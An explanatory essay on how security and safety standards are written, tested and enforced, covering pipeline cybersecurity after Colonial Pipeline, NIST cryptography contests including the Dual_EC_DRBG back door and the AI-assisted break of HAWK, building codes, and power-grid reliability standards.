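The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has been responsible for the security of American pipelines since 2001. It could issue binding rules but instead published voluntary guidelines in 2011, and revised them in 2018 to include a section modelled on the NIST framework. Later in 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that operators of at least 34 of the 100 highest-risk pipeline systems had told TSA they had no critical facilities, which exempted them from the guidelines' stronger measures.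 In 2014, TSA's pipeline security staff had consisted of one person.

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. In late April 2021, criminals entered its network through a disused remote-access account that was still active and needed only a password. On 7 May they encrypted business computers and demanded payment. The malware apparently did not reach the machines that run the pipeline, but Colonial shut the whole line as a precaution and began restarting it on 12 May. Drivers rushed to fill up, and thousands of petrol stations ran dry. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half.

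The guidelines already covered controlling access to computer systems, so this was a familiar weakness. Colonial had also put off a voluntary security review offered by TSA.

TSA issued its first binding directive on 27 May, 20 days after the attack. Operators of critical pipelines had to report incidents within 12 hours, name a cybersecurity coordinator, compare their practices with the voluntary guidelines and report any gaps within 30 days. A second directive in July required specific technical measures. TSA could move this fast because Congress had already given it emergency powers to issue directives without a public comment period, and because it could start from the text of the guidelines.

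The second directive fitted the industry poorly. Operators objected that it applied office practices, such as fixed deadlines for installing software patches, to control systems that they cannot easily stop or restart. In July 2022 TSA replaced most of the detailed requirements with required outcomes, such as keeping a pipeline running safely if the office network is compromised. Each operator must now write its own plan for achieving these outcomes, get TSA's approval, test the measures and report the results. TSA proposed a permanent regulation in November 2024, after the emergency directives had been in use for more than three years.

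The industry also had a consensus standard for the security of pipeline control systems, written under the American Petroleum Institute. The 2009 edition was still current on the day of the attack. The next edition, which the committee had started years earlier, came out in August 2021.

### How NIST's cryptography competitions work

NIST checks cryptographic standards differently. It has chosen several of its most important algorithms by open competition, beginning with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which it adopted in 2001 after a Belgian design won the contest. NIST publishes its requirements, and anyone may submit a full specification with working code. It then posts the entries and invites everyone to try to break them. After several rounds, it selects one or more of the remaining entries and drafts a federal standard for public comment.

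The contest that HAWK entered is for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody altered it. A large quantum computer could forge most signatures in use today, so NIST wants replacements. It had already chosen some when it called for more in 2022, mainly to avoid depending on a single kind of mathematics. It received 50 submissions in June 2023 and accepted 40, then cut them to 14 in October 2024. NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) reduced the field to nine in May and opened another round of about two years.

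Designers have a strong incentive to attack rival designs, and academics can build careers on a successful break. In its message to researchers, *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, NIST credited such attacks with shaping its choices and correcting mistakes in designs that later became standards.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a known weakness that stayed in the standard

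Encryption needs random numbers, because an attacker who can predict them can often work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four random-number generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and also helps secure government systems. The generator had not gone through an open competition.

The generator uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, which the standard printed without explaining their origin. At each step it holds a secret number s. It outputs most of the digits of the first coordinate of the point sQ, and takes the first coordinate of sP as its next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. From one block of output, that person can try the 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, recover the point sQ, and multiply it by d:

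d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next secret number, and with it all later output. Nobody else can feasibly calculate d from P and Q.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this possible back door at a conference in August 2007. Other cryptographers had already found that the generator's output was slightly biased, and it was far slower than the alternatives. The generator still stayed in the standard. It was also in an international ISO/IEC standard, so a formal consensus process had not kept it out either. The security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used software library, and Reuters later reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included setting that default.

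NIST advised against using the generator only in September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed it from the standard in 2015. Nobody outside the NSA has proved that the agency knows d, though few cryptographers now doubt it. An outside panel that reviewed the episode for NIST in 2014 urged the institute to build its own expertise and not defer to the NSA.

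The danger extended beyond the NSA. In 2015 the equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's own version of Q, which would let whoever chose the new point read traffic customers believed was private.

### HAWK: a candidate that fell to an AI model

HAWK is a scheme designed for small, fast signatures. It hides a very regular lattice, a grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, behind a scrambled description. Forging a signature should require recognising the original grid. By May 2026 HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review, over two years by Anthropic's count, though NIST's report that month still noted its "relatively novel security assumptions".

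Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) announced a cryptographic attack developed by its AI model Claude Mythos Preview. The model worked with one researcher, who was not a specialist in lattices and mostly gave advice on managing the project. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage. The mathematicians Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would reveal the key. The model found such a symmetry and a practical way to reach it.

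Anthropic described the result as cutting HAWK's key strength in half, because an attacker now has to solve a lattice problem of about half the size. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) estimates that the attack takes 2^108 operations for the smaller proposed version, down from 2^150, and 2^182 for the larger one, down from 2^288, so the exponents fall by 28% and 37% rather than by half. Breaking the smaller version now takes about four trillion times fewer operations. That is still impractical, but it is well below the roughly 2^143 operations that NIST uses for its lowest security category. On a deliberately weak version, the attack recovered the key in a few hours on one server.

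The designers confirmed the attack and withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication, according to The Hacker News (2026). Larger keys would restore its security, but HAWK would lose the efficiency that was its main attraction.

In one sense public review worked, because the flaw came to light before anyone depended on the scheme, and NIST had planned two more years of testing. SIKE also failed late. It had reached the fourth round of an earlier NIST contest when researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. HAWK's designers accepted the result at once, whereas Dual_EC_DRBG stayed in place for six years after its weakness became public.

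The reviewers had come troublingly close to finding the attack. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), by the cryptographer Matthew Green on his blog Cryptography Engineering, points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human also reached similar results later that week, though knowing that an attack exists helps a great deal. *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) revealed a simpler gap. It refuted a separate security claim, partly because HAWK's reference software barely checked whether a public key was valid.

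So two rounds without a break were weaker evidence than they seemed. The few specialists in lattices had dozens of candidates to examine, and no one was paying them to try every combination of existing results. AI models make that kind of search much easier. They also make plausible mistakes, so people have to check their work. Anthropic's model took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened form of AES, and two researchers then needed almost a month to become confident it was right. A standards body that invites AI-assisted attacks will need more reviewers, or more proofs that a computer can check.

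This method works because a cipher is fully described on paper, so anyone can attack a copy without asking permission. SP 800-171 can't be tested this way, because finding out whether it works requires testing the companies that follow it.

### What compliance does for breach rates

Nobody seems to have assigned firms at random to comply with a security standard and then counted the breaches. The available comparisons are weaker.

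Verizon, which investigates card breaches, reported in 2015 that none of the breached companies it had examined in ten years was fully compliant with PCI DSS when it was breached. This is weaker evidence for the standard than it seems, because investigators look much harder after a breach than an assessor does beforehand, and with hundreds of detailed requirements they will usually find something. Full compliance is also uncommon. In Verizon's figures for 2019, only about 28% of organisations maintained it between annual assessments.

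Certification did not prevent two of the largest card thefts. Heartland, a payment processor, passed its assessment in April 2008 and lost data on about 130 million cards to an intrusion that year. Visa then removed it from the list of compliant firms and said that no breached company had yet been found compliant. If a firm can lose its compliant status retroactively because of a breach, breaches cannot count as evidence against the standard. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and two months later thieves began stealing about 40 million card numbers from it.

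The evidence is better for short lists of basic measures. The British government says that organisations with the controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme, such as prompt updates and properly configured firewalls, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful firms are more likely to apply for the certificate, so some of that difference would exist without it. In a 2014 study of American healthcare organisations, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson found that investing in security before a breach was associated with fewer failures, but that the benefit was smaller where regulation had forced the investment. On this evidence, the controls probably help, but it is hard to tell how much the certificate adds.

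### Why attackers and shared software make losses correlated

When a security standard blocks one kind of attack, attackers try another. After October 2015, American card networks made shops without chip readers liable for certain losses from counterfeit cards. By March 2019, counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was down 87%, according to Visa. But fraudsters moved to online purchases, where the chip gives no protection, so total fraud fell by much less. Attackers can also learn from a public standard which defences to expect, and they can keep adapting for years while the committee works on the next edition.

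Shared software adds a second problem, because an attacker can reuse one success thousands of times. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the NotPetya malware in an update to an accounting program that many companies used to file taxes in Ukraine. The malware got in when companies installed the update from a trusted supplier, which is normally good practice. It then spread across corporate networks worldwide and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. Even fully patched machines were at risk, because the malware stole passwords from one computer and used them on the next.

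Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, about 100 firms suffer one every year, and a year with 200 practically never happens. Now suppose half of each firm's risk comes from a single shared flaw, with a 0.5% chance per year that someone exploits it everywhere. The long-run average is still about 100 breaches a year, but in 199 years out of 200 only about 50 firms suffer a breach, and in the remaining year all 10,000 do. The chance of going 30 years without the shared breach is 86% (0.995^30). Anyone who judged the standard by those 30 years would estimate the risk at half its true size.

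Auditing each firm separately does little to reduce the risk that a flaw in shared software will harm many firms at once, because an auditor can pass every firm without asking what software they have in common. Insurers, who would have to pay for those losses, have become wary of this risk. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

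## Buildings: model codes and the disasters they plan for

Earthquakes and hurricanes, like flaws in shared software, can cause damage in thousands of places at once. Unlike attackers, they do not adapt to better defences, so engineers can study one disaster and design for the next. In the United States, private organisations write most of the resulting building rules, and state and local governments turn them into law.

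### From research to the building inspector

A model code is a complete set of building rules that a private body publishes for governments to adopt. The main publisher is the International Code Council (ICC), which brought together three regional organisations in 1994 and issued its first national codes in 2000. Its International Building Code covers most buildings, and its International Residential Code covers houses and townhouses of up to three storeys. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) publishes the National Electrical Code and many fire standards.

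Much of the engineering behind the International Code Council's (ICC) model codes is in other documents. The codes cite more than 1,500 standards, according to a letter the ICC sent to Congress (ICC, 2021). One of the most important is ASCE 7, from the American Society of Civil Engineers, which gives the forces from wind, snow and earthquakes that a building must withstand. Its committees draw on federal research, such as the US Geological Survey's estimates of how strongly the ground may shake in each place.

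A research finding usually has to enter a standard such as ASCE 7, then a model code that cites the new edition, and then state or local law before it affects what anyone builds. Each step has its own timetable:

| Step | Who decides | Usual interval |
|---|---|---|
| ASCE 7 | A committee of engineers and other interested parties | About six years (2010, 2016, 2022) |
| ICC codes | Government officials, after committee hearings | Three years |
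| NFPA codes | Expert committees and NFPA's members, with appeals to a council | Three to five years |
| Adoption | State or local government | No fixed interval |

Anyone can propose a change to an International Code Council (ICC) code. *Code Development*, a guide from the National Association of Home Builders, describes the steps that follow. Committees debate each proposal at two hearings in the first or second year of the cycle. All the proposals then go to a public comment hearing in the third year, and government officials, mostly from building departments, cast the final votes online. The ICC had validated 1,942 of these voters by June 2024, according to its *Code Development Process* (2024).

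States and cities can adopt a model code, amend it or ignore it. Indiana's review of the 2024 building code took 17 public meetings between January 2024 and August 2025, according to the State of Indiana's *Evaluation of Costs and Benefits of Significant Changes in the 2025 IBC* (2025). After adoption, the local building department checks the plans, inspects the work at set stages and can refuse to let anyone occupy the building. Few of the cybersecurity rules had checks this thorough. But the quality of enforcement varies from place to place, and the federal government cannot dictate how strictly a town enforces its code. ICC told Congress that strong enforcement can reduce losses from catastrophic weather by 15% to 25%.

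The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) counts a jurisdiction as hazard-resistant if it uses one of the two latest editions of ICC's codes and has not weakened the provisions on the floods, winds, tornadoes or earthquakes it faces. Only 21% of jurisdictions, covering 38% of the population, qualified in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Association of State Floodplain Managers' *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released*.

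FEMA's *Building Code Adoption Tracking* had given higher figures, 35% of jurisdictions and 55% of the population, for the first quarter of fiscal 2025. Hundreds of towns are unlikely to have repealed their codes in between. FEMA's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Overview* (2025) accepts only the 2021 and 2024 editions, so places on the 2018 edition probably dropped out of the count while their buildings stayed the same. FEMA points out that a community on the 2015 codes is not suddenly unprepared. ICC's letter cites a more worrying finding from a FEMA study, that 30% of new construction had taken place in communities that had no code or had not updated theirs this century.

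### Where Washington relies on the codes

A 1988 law requires federal buildings to follow a nationally recognised model code as far as feasible. The federal government influences other construction mostly through funding. When FEMA pays to rebuild a public facility after a disaster, it requires the facility to meet the latest codes, according to the International Code Council. FEMA also funds work to reduce damage from future disasters, and favours applicants with modern codes.

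That second source of funds has been unreliable. FEMA cancelled its main grant programme in 2025, then reopened it on 25 March 2026 with $1 billion available (International Code Council, 2026). *Counties regroup after FEMA's resiliency grant program resumes* (National Association of Counties, 2026) describes local governments reassessing projects that the cancellation had left uncertain. Builders also object to how FEMA defines a modern code. NAHB (2025) supported a Senate bill on the definition, arguing that giving credit only for the newest edition pushes places to adopt it before they have examined it properly.

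Federal housing programmes can rely on editions of a code that are long out of date. In 2021, according to ICC's letter, the criteria for federally assisted mortgages and public housing still cited the 2009 edition of its energy code, four editions behind the latest. Efficiency rules for federal buildings used the 2015 edition. The federal housing department has instead set its own national construction standards for factory-built mobile homes since 1976, and these override local codes.

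### The home builders' seats

In 2019 the New York Times reported on an agreement between ICC and NAHB that few outsiders had seen. The two organisations signed it in February 2002 and amended it in 2005. It guarantees builders a third of the voting seats on the committees for the residential code, and in return NAHB promised to support the code's adoption by governments. ICC's board extended the agreement to the energy code in 2011. When the agreement was new, Wardell reported in *Code Builders* that builders had already held a third of the seats on the committee behind the first residential code.

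Fine Homebuilding's *Critics Claim Agreement Helps Home-Building Industry Block Tougher Energy Codes* explains why a third of the votes can be enough to block a proposal. The committee had 11 regular voters, four of them from the builders, and a proposal needed six votes. If the builders all voted against it, six of the other seven members had to support it. Government officials could revive a rejected proposal only with a two-thirds majority at the public hearing.

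Projected energy costs for new homes fell by 32% over the 2009 and 2012 editions combined, then by less than 1% in the 2015 edition and less than 2% in the 2018 edition. This timing alone is weak evidence, because the cheapest savings may have come first. But in late 2019 government voters overturned several committee rejections, and the resulting 2021 edition was 8% to 14% more efficient than the 2018 edition, so worthwhile savings had evidently not run out.

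The International Code Council (ICC) and the builders reject the charge of undue control. ICC's *The code development process is open, balanced and inclusive* points out that industry never has a majority on a committee, that regulators fill at least a third of the seats, and that officials with no financial stake cast the final votes. ICC has similar agreements with fire chiefs, fire marshals and others, and the gas industry's association proposes half of the fuel gas committee. NAHB's chairman said that its nominees make up their own minds and that calling the deal secret was "ludicrous". The final vote is a real safeguard, as the 2019 result showed, but builders can still lobby the voters. NAHB encourages its members to make sure friendly local officials are eligible to vote and to send them its voting guide.

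ICC has since made such reversals harder. After the 2019 vote, the builders questioned whether many of the voting officials were eligible and announced an appeal (NAHB, 2020). ICC then moved the energy code to a process in which two balanced committees decide, with no final government vote (NAHB, 2021). ICC argued that such a technical subject needed longer debate. Under a new "three strikes rule" for the other codes, a proposal that fails at both committee hearings and at the public hearing no longer reaches the final vote.

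NAHB supported that rule, and its *2027 Building Codes Finalized* (2026) reports that it got the outcome it wanted on 85% of proposals affecting home building, including the defeat of stricter wildfire requirements modelled on California's. It lost some significant votes, including one that extends flood-resistant design to areas with a 1-in-500 chance of flooding each year. The 85% doesn't prove capture, since some of the defeated proposals may have been bad, but the builders plainly have a lot of influence for a group that never holds a majority.

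The dispute continues after the vote on the model code. In 2008 government voters added a requirement for fire sprinklers in new houses. Builders then took their objections to the states, and only California and Maryland now require the sprinklers statewide.

### The steel companies at NFPA's annual meeting

NFPA's members, unlike ICC's, could vote on a code even if they had a commercial interest in it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) describes how one industry used that rule. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, and asked NFPA to allow it in the 1981 National Electrical Code. One of NFPA's expert panels agreed. The proposal then went to the 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority of the members present would decide.

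Nearly all conduit sold at the time was steel. Allied Tube, the largest American producer, and its allies recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against the plastic product. Allied alone brought 155, including staff from divisions that sold nothing electrical and the wife of a sales director. The steel group spent over $100,000 on fees and expenses, and its leaders directed the voting with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost 394 to 390. If all 230 recruits voted, it would have passed 390 to 164 without them.

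NFPA's board rejected Indian Head's appeal because the steel group, though it had circumvented the rules, had not broken them. A jury later awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled. Allied argued that governments routinely adopt the electrical code, so trying to influence it deserved the same protection as lobbying a legislature. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two, reasoning that NFPA had no official authority and that some of the people making its decisions stood to gain from keeping competitors out.

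The fear that burning plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise had a scientific basis, and the jury accepted that Allied partly believed its own case. But the vote depended on how many people each side could bring, and few of the recruits had the technical documents. NFPA later approved the product, for buildings under three storeys in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

NFPA now has several protections against a repeat. It limits any one interest to a third of a technical committee, according to Campus Safety's *How NFPA Committees Develop Codes*. Anyone who wants to change a text at the members' meeting must give notice, and a committee screens the motion first, as Security Sales & Integration's *Fire Side Chat* explains. New members must wait 180 days to vote, and the losing side can appeal to NFPA's Standards Council. The threat of antitrust suits also deters misconduct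 by companies, but it mainly protects competitors. Indian Head could sue because it had lost sales, whereas people who live with a weak safety standard usually have no comparable claim.

### An explicit target for earthquakes

Before 2010, ASCE 7 based earthquake design on a level of shaking that each site had a 2% chance of exceeding in 50 years. *Risk-targeted versus current seismic design maps for the conterminous United States* (2007) explained why this did not protect buildings equally everywhere. Nobody knows exactly how much shaking a building will survive, and some collapse in weaker shaking than the map shows while others withstand stronger shaking. The chance of collapse therefore depends on the full range of earthquakes possible at a site, which differs between regions.

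The 2010 edition, ASCE 7-10, set the target directly. It bases the design on shaking that should produce "a 1 percent probability of collapse" within 50 years, in the wording given by Luco (2011), in *Development of Risk-Targeted Earthquake Ground Motions for use in ASCE 7*. If p is the chance of collapse in one year, and the years are independent, then:

1 − (1 − p)^50 = 0.01

This gives p ≈ 0.0002, or about 1 in 5,000 per year, which is the rate Loth and Baker (2014) use. Among 100,000 buildings exactly at the target, 20 would collapse per year on average.

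Hardly any year would be close to the average. Suppose that all 100,000 buildings are in one region, and that only an earthquake that strikes about once in 500 years can make any of them collapse. Most residents would never see a collapse, but when the earthquake came, it would destroy about 10,000 buildings.

The standard also accepts different risks for different buildings. STRUCTURE magazine's *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives* reports that, in the most severe shaking considered in design, the standard allows up to a 10% chance of partial or total collapse for an ordinary building. The limit is 6% for buildings whose failure would endanger many people, and 3% for essential ones such as hospitals.

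Engineers and government scientists chose how much risk to accept and wrote it down, as nuclear regulators have done for reactors. They settled on roughly the risk that the old maps already implied for much of the western United States. Probably few of the state and local politicians who adopt the code have heard of the number. But anyone who thinks it too high or too low can argue with it, whereas the ISO standard for medical device risk offers no such figure. Making the target explicit did not always make the rules stricter. The shaking that buildings must be designed for fell by as much as 30% in parts of the central Mississippi valley, near Charleston and on the Oregon coast.

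Nobody has verified the 1% figure by counting collapses, and the models used to calculate it can be wrong. In 1994 the Northridge earthquake near Los Angeles cracked the welded joints of more than 100 steel-framed buildings, a type that engineers had considered among the safest. None collapsed, but they shared a weakness that the code did not account for. The target also covers only collapse, so a building can protect everyone inside and still be damaged beyond repair. Close to some large faults, ASCE 7 caps the shaking that buildings must be designed for, which leaves them with a collapse risk above 1%.

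### From the World Trade Center and Joplin to the codes

NIST spent three years investigating the collapse of the World Trade Center towers in September 2001 and published 30 recommendations in 2005. The International Code Council (ICC) accepted a first set of changes for a 2007 supplement to its building code. Officials approved more in September 2008, and NIST's *Changes to ICC Building and Fire Codes* lists 23 that appeared in the 2009 codes. These included a third exit stairway for buildings over 420 feet tall and 50% wider stairs in new buildings with sprinklers. NIST reported that another 17 changes, approved in May 2010, went into the 2012 edition.

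Several of these changes make it easier for people to get out. Stairwells in buildings over 75 feet must have markings that glow in the dark, and an evacuation elevator can replace the third stairway, according to Building Design+Construction. Other changes make buildings more resistant to fire. Sprayed-on fireproofing must perform four times better than before in buildings between 75 and 420 feet, and more than seven times better in taller ones.

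NIST's first recommendation, which called for rules against progressive collapse, did worse. In a progressive collapse, the failure of one part of a building brings down much of the rest. NIST (2008) described a proposal based on rules that Britain had used for a generation, since a gas explosion in one flat brought down a corner of Ronan Point, a 22-storey London tower, in 1968. Repeated attempts to add detailed provisions on progressive collapse to ICC's code met resistance, as did proposals on wind-tunnel tests and on how far tall buildings may sway. The 2009 code included a narrower rule on how firmly the structural parts of some high-rises must be tied together.

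An International Code Council committee that reviewed the proposals said that risk analysis is "difficult to quantify and reduce to code language". Geologists can estimate how often a fault will slip, but nobody has a comparable estimate for attacks on skyscrapers, so there was no agreed target for judging whether a stronger frame was worth its cost. A wider staircase is easier to agree on because it helps in any fire.

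The tornado that struck Joplin, Missouri, on 22 May 2011 killed 161 people and caused nearly $3 billion in damage. At the time, the American Society of Civil Engineers' standard for structural loads, ASCE 7, had no requirements for tornadoes. NIST published its investigation in 2014, and work on tornado loads began that year. ENR reported that the society published the first tornado chapter, in ASCE 7-22, on 1 December 2021. ICC's structural committee approved the chapter 14–0 for the 2024 building code. ASCE (2022) expected most communities to make it law no earlier than about 2025, 14 years after the tornado.

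The chapter is also fairly modest. In the tornado-prone part of the country, it covers essential buildings such as hospitals and others whose failure would endanger many people, but not ordinary houses. According to Walls & Ceilings, the loads are for the weaker, more common tornadoes. This makes sense because about 97% of American tornadoes fall in the lower three of the six classes on the standard intensity scale, NIST (2023) calculated, and even in Joplin, which suffered a tornado of the highest class, 72% of the affected area had winds within those lower three classes. A hospital built to the chapter might still fail in the other 28%, where winds were stronger.

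### The buildings that are already there

Owners don't have to rebuild their houses when ICC publishes a new edition of a code. American builders complete roughly 1.5 million homes a year, about 1% of existing homes, so ten years after a place adopts a stricter code, about nine in ten of its homes may still predate it. ICC's separate code for repairs and alterations does not require full compliance with the rules for new construction.

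Engineers have standards for assessing and strengthening old buildings against earthquakes. *New Ground Motion Spectral Response Accelerations for Seismic Retrofit of Existing Buildings* (Luco and Pekelnicky, 2012) describes an effort to bring them closer to the targets for new buildings. Owners usually do not have to follow these standards unless a government orders it. A 2004 New York City law gave owners of tall office buildings until 2019 to install sprinklers. In 2015 Los Angeles ordered owners to strengthen about 13,500 wooden apartment buildings with weak ground floors. It allowed 25 years for the more difficult work on old concrete buildings, and a large earthquake could strike at any time in that period.

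### Do the codes reduce losses?

A 2020 FEMA study projected that modern codes could save $600 billion by 2060, as Building Design+Construction reported, and the National Institute of Building Sciences put the savings at $11 for every $1 spent. Both figures are model estimates that depend heavily on what is counted as a cost. NAHB's *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020) objected that the newest codes raise the price of homes even where disasters are unlikely. The builders have an interest in saying so, but a national average can hide places where a stricter code isn't worth it.

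Comparisons after real disasters are more convincing. After Hurricane Charley hit Florida in 2004, the insurance industry's research institute compared houses in one county by age. Those built after the area strengthened its rules in 1996 had 60% fewer claims than older houses, and the average claim was 42% smaller. There is less evidence for earthquakes, because none has yet tested a large American city built mostly to current codes.

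Some of the best evidence comes from wildfires. Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower's *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (2021) compared homes of different ages in the path of the same fires. A California home built in 2008 or later was about 40% less likely to burn down than one built in 1990. The improvement appeared just after the state tightened its codes, and the study found nothing similar in places without such codes, where owners could take the same precautions voluntarily. The codes also protected neighbours, since a house that does not catch fire cannot spread it. Even so, only three of 13 Western states have statewide rules for both fire-resistant construction and the cleared space around a home, according to Claims Journal's *Report Shows Gaps in Wildfire-Resistant Construction Requirements Across Western States* (2026).

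## The power grid: standards that industry votes on

Towns can decline to adopt a model building code, but the companies that run the American power grid have had to follow national reliability standards since 2007. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, drafts the standards, and industry, customers and public bodies vote on them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then decides whether they become binding, and companies that break them face fines. Even with this unusually strong legal backing, the private process took more than 13 years after widespread failures in 2011 to produce a rule requiring power plants to protect their equipment from freezing.

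### Why voluntary rules became mandatory

Utilities set up NERC in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast, and for almost four decades they followed its rules voluntarily. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, three high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees that their owner, FirstEnergy, had let grow too tall. The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room had failed, so its operators did not realise how serious the problem was. Power shifted onto other lines, which overloaded and disconnected, and within about an hour the failure had spread across eight states and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people.

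A joint American and Canadian task force found that companies had violated several of NERC's rules, which NERC had no power to enforce. It recommended mandatory standards with penalties. Congress required them in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. In 2006 FERC chose NERC to write and enforce the standards, and the first 83 became enforceable in June 2007.

Under section 215, FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to produce one on a particular subject, but it can't write the text itself. In July 2026, for example, it ordered standards for data centres and other large computing loads, according to *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026). Neither FERC nor NERC can use section 215 to make a company build more power plants or transmission lines.

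NERC and its regional bodies audit companies, which also report many of their own violations. The penalty depends on how much the requirement matters to the grid and how badly the company missed it. The maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual penalties are usually far below what that would allow. Florida Power & Light paid $25 million in 2009 over a 2008 blackout, and a utility that the press identified as Duke Energy paid $10 million in 2019 for 127 violations of the cybersecurity standards.

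### How the ballot works

Voters belong to ten segments. Six are for organisations that own, run or trade on the grid: transmission owners, regional grid operators, utilities that serve customers, utilities that depend on other companies' lines, generators, and electricity marketers. The other four are for large customers, small customers, government bodies and regional reliability organisations.

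NERC's *Request for Feedback* (2025), a white paper on reforming the process, explains how the count works. At least 75% of the people who signed up for a ballot must respond. In each segment, NERC divides the yes votes (y) by the yes votes plus the no votes that came with comments (n). It ignores abstentions and no votes without comments. It then averages the results across the k segments that voted, and the standard passes if

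(1/k) × Σ y/(y + n) ≥ 2/3

A segment with fewer than ten voters counts for less, so one with four voters carries 40% of the normal weight.

This formula would have weakened the steel companies' tactics at NFPA's annual meeting, because packing one segment with recruits can change only about a tenth of the result. But it also gives industry a veto. If all ten segments have full weight and the four outside the industry vote yes unanimously, the standard still fails unless support in the six industry segments averages at least 44%, since (4 + 6 × 0.44)/10 is about two-thirds. In practice the threshold is higher, because the two customer segments rarely attract enough voters to carry full weight. A utility that owns both lines and power plants can also vote in more than one segment, and some people told NERC that large utilities dominate the process this way.

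Congress did not require this voting. Section 215 requires notice, public comment, due process, openness and balance, much like the rules for consensus standards, but the two-thirds threshold comes from NERC's own procedures. In 2023, NERC dropped its requirement to maintain ANSI accreditation but largely kept the voting method.

NERC's board must adopt a standard before it goes to FERC. If members vote down a standard that FERC has ordered, the board can have one drafted and adopt it despite the vote. The board had this power for over a decade before first using it in 2024, for a standard meant to keep solar farms, wind farms and batteries connected during grid disturbances. Since 2023, the board itself has also been able to order work on a new standard.

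### Cold weather: ten years of warnings

In the southern United States, many power plants have no building around their boilers and turbines, because an enclosure would trap heat in summer. In a hard freeze, water can turn to ice in the thin tubes that connect to pressure sensors. The sensors then give false readings, and the plant may shut down. Insulation, windbreaks and electric heating cables can prevent this, but the owner has to pay for them every year and may need them only once or twice a decade.

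In February 2011, a cold front knocked out 29,700 megawatts of generation in the Southwest and forced grid operators to cut power to customers. NERC staff proposed a mandatory winterisation standard the next year. The Standards Committee, a group of industry and other representatives that managed the drafting process, accepted the proposal for comment in September 2012 and appointed a team to work on it.

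NERC's *Project 2013-01 Cold Weather Preparedness SAR Recommendation and Lessons Learned* (2013) describes what happened next. In March 2013 the team presented its work to more than 200 people online and prepared a revised proposal for comment. On 2 April, NERC staff told the team that two other committees wanted the project stopped. These committees traced the 2011 failures to companies "not sharing institutional knowledge and business practices", and one of them had just approved a voluntary guideline on winter preparation. The team recognised that most of the industry also opposed a standard, and it recommended rejecting the proposal. In June 2013 the proposal went back to the Standards Committee, which rejected it.

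A guideline might have been enough if the only problem had been that plant owners didn't know how to protect their equipment. But an owner who knew how could still decide that it wasn't worth the money, and a guideline does little to change that decision.

Cold weather knocked out another 19,500 megawatts in January 2014 and 15,800 in January 2018. NERC started work on mandatory requirements only after the 2018 event, and it had not finished when a much worse storm hit in February 2021.

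### February 2021

FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations*, the preliminary findings of a joint inquiry with NERC, counted 1,045 generating units that failed, ran below capacity or could not start. At the worst point, 61,800 megawatts were unavailable because of the cold. For more than two days, the main Texas grid was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts, nearly half of its record winter demand. Freezing caused 44% of the individual failures, and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused another 31%. Mechanical and electrical faults made up 21% and also became more common as the temperature fell.

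These failures were closely linked. The cold raised demand for heating, froze power plants, and more than halved gas production in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana, all in the same week. Grid operators had to cut off customers to keep the system stable, including some gas facilities that supplied power plants. Most of the gas facilities that the inquiry surveyed had not been marked as critical. FERC found that gas shortages had begun before the power cuts, but the cuts made them worse.

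Over 4.5 million people lost power and at least 210 died, according to FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024). Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the loss at $80 billion to $130 billion. Early on 15 February, the Texas grid came within minutes of a complete collapse, after which a restart might have taken weeks. NERC had no winterisation requirement in force, so it could not fine a plant owner for ignoring its guideline.

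### The standards that followed

The industry still did not hurry. RTO Insider's *NERC Standards Committee Delays Action on Cold Weather SAR* reported that after the storm the committee voted to delay a new proposal, despite a plea from a NERC vice president. The requirements came in stages:

| Standard | Main requirement | FERC approval | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-011-2, IRO-010-4, TOP-003-5 | Cold-weather plans, training and data sharing | 24 Aug 2021 | 1 Apr 2023 |
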